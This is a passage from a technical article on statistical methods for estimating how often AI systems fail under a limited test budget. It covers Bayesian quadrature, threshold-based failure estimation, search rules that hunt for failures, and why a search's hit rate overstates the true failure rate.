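The share of variance removed is ρ². The mutual information between the result and S, which measures how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about S, is −½ log(1 − ρ²). The test multiplies the precision by 1/(1 − ρ²). All three increase with ρ², so they rank inputs in the same order.

| First test | Share of variance removed | Information in bits | Precision multiplied by |
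|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt | 71% | 0.90 | 3.49 |
| B prompt | 18% | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| C prompt | 2.4% | 0.02 | 1.02 |

The three measures can disagree, however, if tests differ in cost and the tester divides each measure by the price. Suppose an A prompt costs $5 to run and grade, a B prompt $1 and the C prompt $0.50. The A prompt gives the most information per dollar, at 0.18 bits. The B prompt removes the most variance per dollar, at 18%. The C prompt has the highest precision per dollar, at 2.05.

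Precision per dollar is a bad rule. Once the tester has run C, she would learn nothing from repeating it, but the repeat would still score 1/0.50 = 2, more than any other prompt. In experiments by Gessner and colleagues, the rule kept returning to the cheapest input in this way. A useful measure has to be zero for a test that is uncorrelated with S. Information about S and variance removed from S both meet this requirement, and they rank tests similarly when ρ² is below about 0.5, which is likely once the tester has run a few prompts.

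Both can still be short-sighted near the end of a budget. With exactly $5 left, the tester should run an A prompt, which leaves 29% of the variance. If she starts with a B prompt because it removes more variance per dollar, she can no longer afford an A prompt, and even running every B and C prompt would leave 78% of the variance.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) divides the input space into regions and adds tests in batches whose size can vary by region. To compare regions fairly, it divides each batch's expected variance reduction by the number of tests in the batch.

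### Cheaper sources of information

Sometimes a tester can learn about a score that is slow to compute from one that is faster to compute. Gessner and colleagues model both scores with a joint Gaussian process that includes their correlation, and use the acquisition function to choose which score to compute as well as the input. They tried this on simulations of the spread of an infection. A detailed simulation took about 16 seconds per run, while a simplified set of equations took 0.008 seconds. After the starting data, the combined method needed one more run of the detailed simulation to estimate the peak number of infected people, while ordinary Bayesian quadrature needed six. The simplified equations alone gave a biased answer.

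For language models, the expensive score might come from a person and the cheap one from a model judge. Suppose the two scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8, and the same kernel describes how both vary between prompts. A judge's score has 0.8², or 64%, of the gain of a human score. If the judge's score costs a fiftieth as much, it is the better purchase at first. But judge scores cannot remove more than 64% of the variance. Even if the judge scored all ten prompts in the pool, the standard deviation of S would be 0.156, while a single human score on an A prompt would reduce it to 0.139.

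The tester can also use human labels to learn how to convert judge scores into human ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing the budget in this case:

human labels per judge score = √[ (judge cost × σ²_cal) / (label cost × σ²_eval) ]

Here σ²_cal is the variance from learning the conversion, and σ²_eval is the variance from scoring a limited number of prompts. If the two are equal and a label costs 100 times as much as a judge score, the tester should buy one label for every ten judge scores. If she reuses the conversion to evaluate four systems, the ratio doubles to one label for every five judge scores. The paper's experiment used labels for only 5% of examples, fewer than the rule recommends, but still ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

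*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for dividing a budget between a cheap rater and an accurate one while keeping the estimate unbiased. It finds that the rules save the most on tasks where some examples are much harder than others.

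## When earlier results should change the next test

A tester who uses integral variance reduction with a fixed kernel will test the ten-prompt pool in the order A, B, A, C whether the prompts pass or fail. If she had 200 tests, she could write out the whole list before running the first one.

A classical theorem shows that, for many averages, a test plan that ignores earlier results can be as good as any plan that uses them. Ignoring the results still looks wasteful, because most testers would want to try more refund questions after three in a row fail.

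### Why a fixed list can be enough

*Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) describes the theorem, which Smolyak and Bakhvalov proved. Suppose the tester knows only that the score function f belongs to a class F. She chooses n inputs, either all at once or each after seeing the earlier scores, and estimates the average S from their exact scores. Her worst-case error is the largest error she could make on any function in F.

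The class is *convex* if every weighted average of two functions in F also belongs to F. It is *symmetric* if F contains −f whenever it contains f. When both conditions hold, no adaptive rule has a smaller worst-case error than the best fixed list of inputs combined with a weighted sum of the results. That smallest error is

e(n, F) = min over x₁, …, xₙ of max { S(f) : f in F and f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ) = 0 }

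The best list therefore leaves the least room for a function that is zero on every tested input and still has a large average.

Take any adaptive rule and suppose that it gets a score of zero on each of the n inputs it tests. Let h be the function in F that is zero on all of those inputs and has the largest average, S(h). Because F is symmetric, it also contains −h. The rule receives only zeros in both cases, so it gives the same estimate for h and −h. Their averages differ by 2S(h), so the estimate is wrong by at least S(h) for one of them.

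Those n inputs can also be used as a fixed list. If two functions f and g in F have the same scores on the list, then (f − g)/2 is also in F and is zero on the list, so the averages of f and g differ by at most 2S(h). An estimate halfway between the lowest and highest averages consistent with the scores is never wrong by more than S(h), so the fixed list does at least as well as the adaptive rule that produced it.

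Novak gives the example of functions of one input between 0 and 1 whose values and slopes stay between −1 and 1. Testing the midpoints of n equal intervals gives a worst-case error of 1/(4n), which is 0.00125 for 200 tests, and no adaptive rule can achieve a smaller worst-case error.

The theorem is about worst-case error, while Bayesian quadrature minimises average error under its prior, but the reason is similar. Under a Gaussian process, a value 0.3 above the prior mean is as likely as one 0.3 below it, so a surprising result in either direction leaves the same uncertainty.

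### Exceptions to the theorem

The theorem covers averages of f, which are linear, so doubling every score doubles the average. For other quantities, using earlier results to choose the next test can greatly reduce the worst-case error. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, give the example of finding where an increasing function crosses zero. The worst-case error is 1/(2(n + 1)) if all n tests are fixed in advance, but at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ with bisection, which always tests the middle of the remaining interval. For ten tests, these are about 0.045 and 0.0005.

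Suppose the summariser's failure score only rises with document length, and the tester wants to know the shortest document, from 1 to 100 pages, on which the score reaches 0.5. There are 101 possible answers, including "none". Bisection always finds the right one in seven tests. Seven tests chosen in advance divide the answers into eight groups, so at least one group contains 13 or more answers that she cannot tell apart.

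The class of functions also matters. The class of pass/fail scores is not convex, because the average of a pass and a failure is 0.5, which is neither. A class of scores that cannot be negative is not symmetric about zero. But if scores must lie between 0 and 1 and the only other restriction is on their slope, the class is symmetric about 0.5, and the theorem applies once the tester subtracts 0.5 from every score. Knowing that failures are rare would break this symmetry, because it rules out systems that nearly always fail.

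Randomised methods are another exception. The argument above relies on a function h that is zero exactly where the rule will test, and if the rule picks its inputs at random, nobody can construct h in advance. Whether adaptive choice helps randomised methods was an open question for many years, until Stefan Heinrich recently showed that it helps a great deal for some convex and symmetric classes. His examples use only function values, the kind of data a tester collects, according to *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (2026). If each measurement can be any linear quantity and the error falls as a power of 1/n, adaptive choice and randomisation together can raise the exponent by at most 1 for symmetric classes and 1.5 for other convex ones, according to *On the power of adaption and randomization* (2024).

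Finally, the theorem assumes that F is fixed before testing starts, just as integral variance reduction assumes a fixed kernel. If a tester learns the kernel from her results, her list of tests is no longer fixed. In the ten-prompt pool, suppose the first A prompt fails and the second passes. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two A scores has a standard deviation of 0.18, so a difference of 1 is 5.6 standard deviations. If she then lowers the correlation to 0.5, the gain is 0.020 from a third A prompt and 0.010 from the C prompt, so her fourth test becomes an A prompt instead of the C prompt.

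Krieg and Ullrich conclude from this that if adaptive methods clearly do better in some application, a convex and symmetric class describes the functions there poorly. A tester who wants earlier results to guide her choice of tests should therefore change the model. Two common ways to do this are to treat scores as nonnegative and to define failure as crossing a threshold.

### Scores that cannot be negative

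WSABI, short for warped sequential active Bayesian integration, is a method that Gunter and colleagues proposed in 2014. Kanagawa and Hennig (2019) describe it in *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods*. Instead of fitting a Gaussian process to the score f, the tester fits one to a hidden function g and sets

f(x) = α + ½ g(x)²

where α is a small positive constant below the lowest score. A square is never negative, so neither is f. After each test, she converts the score into a value of g, g = √(2(f − α)), and updates the Gaussian process as usual. If m(x) and v(x) are the posterior mean and variance of g, she can estimate S by averaging α + ½m(x)² over the pool.

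The exact variance of f is awkward to work with, so WSABI approximates it. Near its mean, f changes by about m(x) for each unit change in g, which gives f a variance of about m(x)²v(x). The simpler of WSABI's two acquisition functions multiplies this by the squared probability of the input:

a(x) = p(x)² v(x) m(x)²

The factor m(x)² depends on the results and is larger where the predicted score is higher. In the summariser example, the 20-page document scored 0 and the 80-page document scored 1. Documents of 15 and 85 pages are each 5 pages away from a test, so g has the same variance at both lengths. But with α set to 0 for simplicity, and the earlier kernel and prior score of 0.1, m is 0.10 at 15 pages and 1.20 at 85 pages. If both lengths are equally common, WSABI gives the 85-page document 147 times the priority of the 15-page document. If the two results had been swapped, the 15-page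 document would have had the higher priority by the same factor.

The second acquisition function replaces m² with m² + ½v, so it still gives some weight to inputs with low predicted scores. With a prior variance of 0.45 for g, the ratio falls from 147 to about 16. The extra term matters most when nothing has failed. If the prior mean of g is zero and every test so far has scored exactly α, m is zero everywhere and the simpler rule gives every input the same value.

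WSABI's transform suits functions with a few tall peaks, such as the probability densities for which statisticians use it, because the peaks contribute most of the integral and have the least certain predictions. It suits failure scores less well because they are capped at 1, so a prompt that almost certainly fails adds as little uncertainty as one that almost certainly passes. Squaring also prevents negative predictions but allows predictions above 1.

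Adaptive methods of this kind performed well in practice for years before anyone proved that they converge. Kanagawa and Hennig gave the first proof, for rules that multiply an increasing function of the uncertainty at x by a factor b(x) that can depend on earlier results. In WSABI's simpler rule, b is m². Kanagawa and Hennig show that the estimate's error is at most a constant times the largest remaining standard deviation of g, weighted by a chosen function of x. The estimate therefore converges to the true average if the rule eventually reduces that weighted uncertainty toward zero everywhere.

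A condition called *weak adaptivity* ensures this. Roughly, it means that results may influence the choice of test, but not so strongly that the rule neglects part of the input space forever. The proof treats the rule as a weak greedy algorithm, in which each chosen test must have at least a fixed fraction of the largest uncertainty available. WSABI meets this requirement if b always stays between two fixed positive limits. For example, if b never varies by more than a factor of 100, each chosen input has at least a tenth of the largest weighted standard deviation. WSABI's m² can fall to zero where tests pass, so a tester who wants the guarantee should add a small constant to it.

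The proof also assumes that g minus its prior mean belongs to the family of functions that the kernel generates. Kanagawa and Hennig say their convergence rates are not tight, and a tester cannot use the result to predict how accurate her estimate will be after 200 tests.

### Failure as crossing a threshold

Engineers often have a graded measurement, such as the load on a beam, and count a failure whenever it crosses a limit. They want the probability of the failure region, not the average score. In the support assistant example, the probability was 2.0% and the average score was 2.84%. The probability is not linear in f, because doubling a score of 0.1 leaves it below a threshold of 0.5 and so doesn't change the probability.

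With an ordinary Gaussian process for f, the probability that input x reaches the threshold λ is

pₙ(x) = Φ( (μₙ(x) − λ) / σₙ(x) )

where μₙ(x) and σₙ(x) are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the score and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The expected failure probability under the surrogate is the average of pₙ(x) over the pool. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, show that this estimate minimises the expected squared error if the prior is right.

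The table applies the formula to the summariser after its two tests, with λ at 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.3.

| Pages | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure, pₙ | pₙ(1 − pₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 21% | 0.166 |
| 65 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 52% | 0.250 |
| 85 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 95% | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 40% | 0.240 |

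If these five lengths were equally common, the expected failure probability would be 42%. Counting only the lengths with predicted scores above 0.5 would give 40%.

The last column is the variance of the yes/no outcome, fail or pass. It is largest where pₙ is one half and close to zero where pₙ is near 0 or 1. The 85-page document's score is uncertain, but it will almost certainly fail, so testing it would do little to improve the estimate. The most uncertain lengths are near 65 pages, where the prediction crosses the threshold, and near 96 pages, where it falls back towards the prior. The choice of test now depends on earlier results. If the 80-page document had passed with a score of 0, the most uncertain length would have been 50 pages.

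*Stepwise uncertainty reduction*, the approach that Bect and colleagues develop, picks the test that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the failure probability. They found no exact formula for the expected squared error after a test, so they minimise upper bounds on it. One version minimises

J(x) = expected value, after testing x, of (1/M) × Σⱼ pₙ₊₁(xⱼ)(1 − pₙ₊₁(xⱼ))

To calculate J for one candidate, the computer takes 12 representative scores that the test might produce, updates the surrogate for each, recalculates the sum over the pool and takes a weighted average of the 12 sums. This requires far more computation than the gain in integral variance reduction. Bect and colleagues save time by considering only the inputs that the surrogate is most likely to misclassify. Keeping just 10 out of 30,000 inputs added only a few tests to reach a rough estimate and did not increase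 the number needed for a precise one.

One experiment used a standard engineering problem with two inputs and a failure probability of about 0.4%. After 10 initial tests, one version of the rule needed an average of 16 more to bring the estimate within 10% of the correct value and keep it there. A simpler rule, which tests the input whose outcome, pass or fail, is most uncertain, needed 21 after the initial 10. To get within 1%, the two rules needed almost the same number, about 36. Random sampling would need about 25,000 tests for a standard error of 10%.

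The same experiment shows how much it helped to use earlier results when choosing tests. Another rule chooses tests to reduce the average variance of the predicted scores, giving extra weight to inputs whose predictions lie near the threshold. When the extra weight covered only a narrow band around the threshold, the rule needed 37 tests to get within 1%. With a very wide band, the rule behaves almost like one that ignores the results, and it needed about 80 tests. In 17% of the wide-band runs, it had not reached that accuracy after 200 tests.

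Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, derive an interval for the failure probability from the surrogate's chance of misclassifying each input, which is the smaller of pₙ and 1 − pₙ. For a 95% interval, the margin on either side is the average of this chance over the test distribution, divided by 0.05. An average chance of 0.1% gives a margin of 2 percentage points, and an average of 5% or more gives an interval that covers every possible value. These intervals are cautious, since the actual error in test problems with up to six inputs was usually at most a tenth of the margin. But Sorokin and Rao warn that the results depend heavily on the kernel and the prior mean.

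### Bayesian safety validation

These methods need a graded score, but some systems report only pass or fail. Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation, the method behind the runway-detector estimate of 0.58%, for such systems. They replace each pass with a fixed negative number and each failure with the positive number of the same size, fit a Gaussian process to those numbers, and convert its predictions back into values between 0 and 1. An input counts as a predicted failure if its converted value is at least 0.5.

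Each round runs three tests, one from each of three acquisition functions:

- *Uncertainty exploration* picks the input with the largest posterior standard deviation, giving preference to inputs that are likely in use.
- *Boundary refinement* picks an input where the predicted value f̂ is near 0.5, by maximising f̂(1 − f̂) plus a tenth of the standard deviation. It also favours likely inputs.
- *Failure region sampling* draws an input at random from the predicted failure region in proportion to p(x), much as superlevel set sampling and other search rules look for failures.

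Exploration and boundary refinement favor likely inputs at first, but this preference fades over the rounds, so the tests eventually cover the whole input space. At the end, the method labels every point on a fine grid as a pass or a failure and adds up the probabilities of the failing points. For systems whose answers vary from run to run, it instead applies importance weighting to the actual results.

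Moss and colleagues compared the method with random sampling on three artificial problems with two inputs and known failure probabilities. The method's estimates converged in fewer than 1,000 tests on all three problems, and in around 100 on two. Random sampling had larger errors even after about 250,000 tests, and on one problem it never produced a usable estimate. For the runway detector, the method's estimate settled after just over 400 of the 999 tests.

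Part of this advantage comes from the surrogate and part from the choice of tests. To separate the two, Moss and colleagues fitted the same surrogate to 999 tests from four designs that ignore the results, such as an even grid. The best of the four was off by 26%, 17% and 0.3% of the true failure probability on the three problems, while the full method was off by 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because the other designs covered the whole input range regardless of which inputs were likely.

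Another experiment used only 90 tests on a problem with two separate square failure regions, one much less likely than the other.

| Acquisition functions used | Hit rate | Error as a share of the true failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 93.7% |
| Failure region sampling only | 71% | 21.7% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone was very inaccurate, because without exploration it can keep refining the edge of one failure region and miss the other. Exploration with a fixed kernel does not use the results, but alone it was nearly as accurate as all three functions together. With five repetitions of each version, the difference between 4.4% and 3.6% could easily be chance. In this problem, using the results greatly increased the number of failures found but barely improved the estimate.

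An experiment on a simulated decision-making agent whose behaviour varied between runs gave a similar result. For a failure that occurred 15% of the time, the method found failures in 41% of its tests, but its estimate was about as accurate as ordinary sampling's. For a failure that occurred about 0.04% of the time, it found failures in 9% of its tests, and its estimate was also more stable than ordinary sampling's.

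### Splitting a budget between the surrogate and the estimate

Bayesian safety validation uses every test to improve the surrogate and then, for deterministic systems, relies on the surrogate for the estimate. Inputs that the surrogate misclassifies therefore contribute directly to the estimate's error. Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Hybrid Monte Carlo for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, reserve part of the budget to test inputs whose classification is uncertain.

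The tester first runs N tests, mostly near the predicted boundary, to train the surrogate. She then draws a very large number M of inputs from the test distribution, without running them, and ranks them by how unsure the surrogate is about whether they fail. She runs the B most uncertain inputs and updates the surrogate. The estimate is

(1/M) × (failures among the B inputs she ran + predicted failures among the other M − B)

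The total budget N + B is fixed, so she has to decide when to stop training. Every ten tests, she calculates α̂, the share of the M inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail. The standard error of this share, treating the M inputs as a random sample, is √(α̂(1 − α̂)/M). If α̂ has changed by less than that since the last check, further training is affecting the estimate less than sampling error does. She stops training after two such checks in a row and spends the rest of the budget on the inputs whose predictions are most uncertain. She also waits for at least 10 failures, or more if there are many inputs, to avoid stopping before the surrogate has found the failure region.

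Booth and Renganathan tested the method on four artificial functions with two to six inputs, failure probabilities between 0.001% and 0.085%, and budgets of 160 to 800 tests. On all but the simplest function, the method beat spending the whole budget on training. Importance sampling did worst, because it needs more tests than these budgets allowed. The stopping rule did about as well as splitting the budget evenly between training and checking.

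They then applied it to a simulation of airflow over a wing, with seven inputs and a budget of 500 runs that took nearly half an hour each. In two attempts with different starting points, training stopped after 180 and 160 runs, with estimated failure probabilities of 0.0337% and 0.0343%. At that rate, 500 random tests would have less than a one in five chance of including a failure. The agreement is encouraging, but both attempts used the same type of surrogate and could be wrong in the same way. The method runs inputs for which the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, so it never runs a failing input to which the surrogate assigns a high probability of passing.

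Rarer failures require a larger M. If the failure probability is one in a million, reducing the standard error to 10% of that probability takes nearly 100 million inputs. The surrogate must predict the result for each one, though the tester does not have to run them all. For this reason, Booth and Renganathan limited their experiments to failure probabilities of about 0.001% and above.

### What pass/fail labels leave out

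A graded score makes it much easier to locate the boundary. If the summary of a 20-page document scores 0.45 and the threshold for failure is 0.5, the tester learns that slightly longer documents may fail. If she records only a pass, she loses this information, because a perfect summary would get the same label. With the coding that Moss and colleagues use, a pass at 20 pages and a failure at 80 always put the first predicted boundary halfway between them, at 50 pages. She can still find the boundary by testing between passes and failures, but each test gives at most one bit of information.

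For language models, a grader can sometimes provide a severity score. The tester can also run each prompt several times and estimate its failure probability from the pass/fail results. But if she wants the overall share of answers that fail, she needs the average of those probabilities, not the share of prompts above a threshold. That average is linear in the probabilities, so a boundary method would choose tests suited to estimating the wrong quantity.

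The number of input variables is also an obstacle. The systems in these experiments had between one and seven, all numbers that an engineer could adjust, such as an aircraft's glide angle. For functions known only to have limited slopes, Novak gives a worst-case error that falls as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tests and d is the number of input variables. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many tests with two variables, 128 times as many with seven and about 16,000 times as many with 14. ProEval's score features have 14 independent directions when there are 15 earlier models. ProEval avoids this growth by making a much stronger assumption, that a new model's scores are close to a weighted sum of those features.

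## Search rules that look for failures, and why their hit rate is not the failure rate

A tester who wants to find failures and fix them can use search rules that favour inputs with high predicted failure scores. Because they favour these inputs, the rules usually find more failures per test than random sampling does, but the share of their tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in use.

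### Three rules for finding failures

*Expected improvement* looks for the worst failure. Let f* be the highest score so far. A test of x improves on it by f(x) − f* if the new score is higher, and by zero otherwise. The rule picks the input with the largest expected improvement:

EI(x) = (μₙ(x) − f*) Φ(z) + σₙ(x) φ(z), with z = (μₙ(x) − f*) / σₙ(x)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and the other symbols mean the same as in the boundary rules. Expected improvement needs graded scores, because with 0/1 scores no later test can improve on the first failure.

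*Upper confidence bound* picks the input with the largest μₙ(x) + βσₙ(x). With β at 0, it tests the input with the highest prediction. A larger β favours inputs where the surrogate's predictions are more uncertain.

*Superlevel set sampling* looks for many failures. It keeps only the inputs that seem likely to fail, then picks the most uncertain of them:

a(x) = σₙ(x)² if μₙ(x) + βσₙ(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

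An input qualifies if it has at least a 50% chance of reaching the failure threshold λ when β is 0, or at least an 84% chance when β is −1.

In the summariser example, where the 80-page document failed, the rules choose these lengths next with λ at 0.5:

| Rule | Next test | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 82 pages | 99.9% |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 84 pages | 97% |
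| Superlevel set sampling, β = −1 | 87 pages | 86% |
| Superlevel set sampling, β = 0 | 96 pages | 51% |

Expected improvement picks an input next to the known failure, so the test will almost certainly fail but give the tester little new information. Superlevel set sampling with β at 0 picks an input at the edge of the predicted failure region, much as a boundary rule does. None of the three formulas contains p(x), so how common an input is doesn't affect whether it gets picked.

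### Searching a pool and writing new questions

ProEval, which Huang and colleagues released in April 2026, uses one Gaussian process both to estimate a failure rate and to search for failures. Its three search strategies are all based on superlevel set sampling.

The simplest strategy searches a fixed pool. Another strategy looks for failures outside the pool by giving a language model the pool inputs with the highest a(x) as hard examples. The language model has to work out what they have in common and write a harder question. The new questions tend to have the same subject as the examples, so problems about counting apples lead to more of the same. The topic strategy therefore also assigns a topic to each new question and asks the language model to create the same kind of difficulty within that topic.

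ProEval picks topics with UCB1, a standard rule for dividing trials between options. After t tests in total, a topic tested n times scores its hit rate plus √(2 ln t / n). After 40 tests, a topic with 4 failures in 10 tests scores 0.40 + 0.86 = 1.26. A topic with no failures in 2 tests scores 1.92, so the rule picks it ahead of the first topic.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on yes/no questions in the style of StrategyQA and on school maths problems in the style of GSM8K. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions and their reference answers. Each strategy had 10 runs of 100 tests. The table gives the results for the version of ProEval that uses unmodified text embeddings. The diversity score combines how evenly the failures spread over topics with how different their embeddings are, and it cannot exceed 0.75.

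| Source of questions | StrategyQA hit rate | StrategyQA diversity | GSM8K hit rate | GSM8K diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random picks | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, superlevel set sampling | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Generated without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Generated from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Generated from hard examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
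| Generated from hard examples, with topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

In the pool, the search found about three times as many failures as random picks on StrategyQA and four times as many on GSM8K, though the failures it found were somewhat more alike. Adding topics to the hard examples barely changed the diversity score, but on StrategyQA it cut the hit rate from 40.3% to 26.0%, below that of unguided generation. That result may be unusual, because on four other target models every guided strategy beat unguided generation on both tasks. With GPT-5 as the target, for example, guided strategies had hit rates of 15.4% to 18.9% on StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% without guidance.

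Choosing examples with the surrogate rather than at random raised the hit rate on StrategyQA from 22.3% to 40.3%. The gap on GSM8K is wider, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing examples, because there only the guided strategies included an instruction to mimic the examples' reasoning pattern.

Generated questions can have wrong reference answers. Four of the researchers solved a random sample of 80 questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro's reference answers were correct for 90% of them. On five of the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the test missed those failures. It gave a different wrong answer on two and reached the right answer through flawed reasoning on one. Huang and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are lower bounds on the true rates.

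Eight wrong answers are weak evidence for that conclusion. In addition, two of the five generated maths failures that the paper prints have no consistent solution, so a model's wrong answer to them is not evidence of weak arithmetic. One sets two conditions on a boy's age that give different answers, 25½ and 13⅓. The other implies that a quiz player gave 11¼ correct answers.

### Why the hit rate overstates the failure rate

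Suppose a rule picks input x with probability q(x), while customers send it with probability p(x). For 0/1 scores, the expected hit rate is the sum of f(x)q(x) over all inputs, and the failure rate S is the sum of f(x)p(x). The difference is

hit rate − S = Σ f(x) [q(x) − p(x)]

This is positive whenever the rule gives failing inputs more total probability than customers do, as a search rule is designed to do. Random picks estimate the pool's failure rate without bias, so the pool results above show the size of the effect. Treating the search's hit rates of 48% and 30% as failure rates would overstate the pool's failure rates by factors of about 2.8 and 4.3.

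The hit rate also depends on which model writes the questions. With the topic strategy, replacing Gemma 3 27B with GPT-5 as the question writer raised the hit rate on StrategyQA-style questions from 26.3% to 41.5%, even though the target model was the same and no less reliable.

The hit rate also depends on the number of tests. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tried seven sampling rules on DistilBERT, a small language model that they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On one dataset of 1,821 examples, the model's true failure rate was 7.75%. DeepEST, an adaptive rule that picks risky inputs more often, had a hit rate of 45% with 50 tests, 18% with 200 and 9% with 800. The rate fell because DeepEST found most of the easily predicted failures early. If it tested every example in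 the dataset, its hit rate would equal the true failure rate.

The same problem affects red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate can estimate something about a wider population only if the distribution of attack goals and conditions is stated. Otherwise, two systems' attack success rates may not be comparable.

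### Using search results in an estimate

One way for a tester to estimate the failure rate from a search she has already run is to use the surrogate. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance use the tested inputs and their scores, but not the reason she chose those inputs. If she based each choice only on earlier results, and includes the passes as well as the failures, the update is the same as if she had fixed the list of inputs in advance.

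Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 70 failures, and a search of 100 prompts finds 30 of them. The hit rate is 30%, but only 40 of the 900 untested prompts, or 4.4%, would fail. If the surrogate's predictions for those 900 average 0.044, the estimate is (30 + 40)/1,000, or 7.0%, which is correct. If the failures found in the search have raised the average prediction to 0.10, the estimate is (30 + 90)/1,000, or 12%. The search does little to correct this error, because it runs few tests where the surrogate predicts a pass. In the 90-test experiment by Moss and colleagues, failure region sampling alone had the highest hit rate, but its estimate was much less accurate than the one produced by using all three acquisition functions together.

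*Importance weighting* corrects for the selection without relying on the surrogate's predictions. It divides each result by the probability of choosing that input:

estimate of S = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(xᵢ) / (M q(xᵢ))

An input that was twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts half as much. This weighting works only if every input that could fail has some chance of selection. The three search rules above give the top-ranked input a probability of 1 and all the others a probability of 0. For one test from a pool of 1,000, the formula returns 0.001 if the system fails and 0 if it passes, whatever it would do on the other 999 inputs.

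A search that draws inputs at random from a distribution concentrated on failures avoids this problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns such a distribution and uses importance weighting to estimate the error rates of models that are right more than 99.9% of the time. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) calls estimates from reweighted random draws "sampling-based", as opposed to "interpolation-based".

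There is also a simple option that needs neither weights nor a surrogate. After the search, the tester draws a random sample from the untested part of the pool and adds the two parts together:

estimate of S = [failures found by the search + (untested prompts × share of the random sample that fails)] / M

In the example, she searches 100 prompts and draws 100 more at random from the remaining 900. If the search finds 30 failures and 4 of the random prompts fail, her estimate is (30 + 900 × 0.04)/1,000, or 6.6%. The standard error of this method is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 200 random tests, and she can expect to find 34 failures instead of 14. The advantage depends on the search covering a good part of the pool. In a pool of 100,000 prompts with the same failure rate, the 100 searched prompts would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Its standard error would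 be 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random tests.

### Failures found and accuracy of the estimate

*Operational testing* estimates a system's reliability from inputs that represent its real use. Several of its methods choose risky inputs more often and then correct the estimate, so researchers can measure how much accuracy the estimate loses when a method finds more failures. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 selection rules on 17 language models that classify computer code. Each rule chose 200 tests, and the researchers repeated every combination of rule and model 30 times.

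The table shows their results for detecting maintenance problems in code. All the rules except random sampling used the same risk score, which is high when an input's internal representation lies unusually close to training examples of another class. The errors are for the corrected estimates, and both columns give medians.

| Rule | Failures found in 200 tests | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
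| Random sampling | 80 | 3.4 |
| KCenterHT: groups inputs by risk, samples each group at random | 80 | 2.1 |
| MCUCB: sends more tests to groups with high or uncertain failure rates | 126 | 4.0 |
| DeepEST: favours risky inputs, adapting as it goes | 119 | 8.3 |
| RHC sampling: draws risky inputs with higher probability | 119 | 13.2 |

MCUCB found over 50% more failures than random sampling, and its estimate was slightly less accurate. RHC sampling found slightly fewer failures than MCUCB and had more than three times the error. The raw hit rate must be corrected to estimate the failure rate, because 63% of MCUCB's tests found failures, compared with 40% for random sampling. On another task, detecting duplicated code, MCUCB found 62 failures with this risk score, while RHC sampling found 97. The best rule therefore depends on the task as well as the goal.

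The DistilBERT study rated DeepEST and a rule called SUPS as good compromises between accuracy and failures found. The newer study gives weaker support for that rating of DeepEST, whose error was usually at least twice that of random sampling. SUPS can draw the same input more than once, so its failure counts can include repeats. On the dataset with 1,821 examples, it recorded 350 failures in 800 tests, although only about 141 examples in the dataset fail. Its 85 failures in 200 tests can therefore represent at most about 64 different inputs on average.

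### Prompts that fail only sometimes

When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a few runs can easily miss a failure. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in 5 runs and a 95% chance in 150.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured what the extra runs reveal. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and collected 5 answers per prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

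| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers each | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers each | 1,554 | 290 |

The failure rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that testing each prompt only a few times substantially underestimates operational risk. The AIRBench results support this conclusion for the number of prompts that can fail, but not for the average failure rate.

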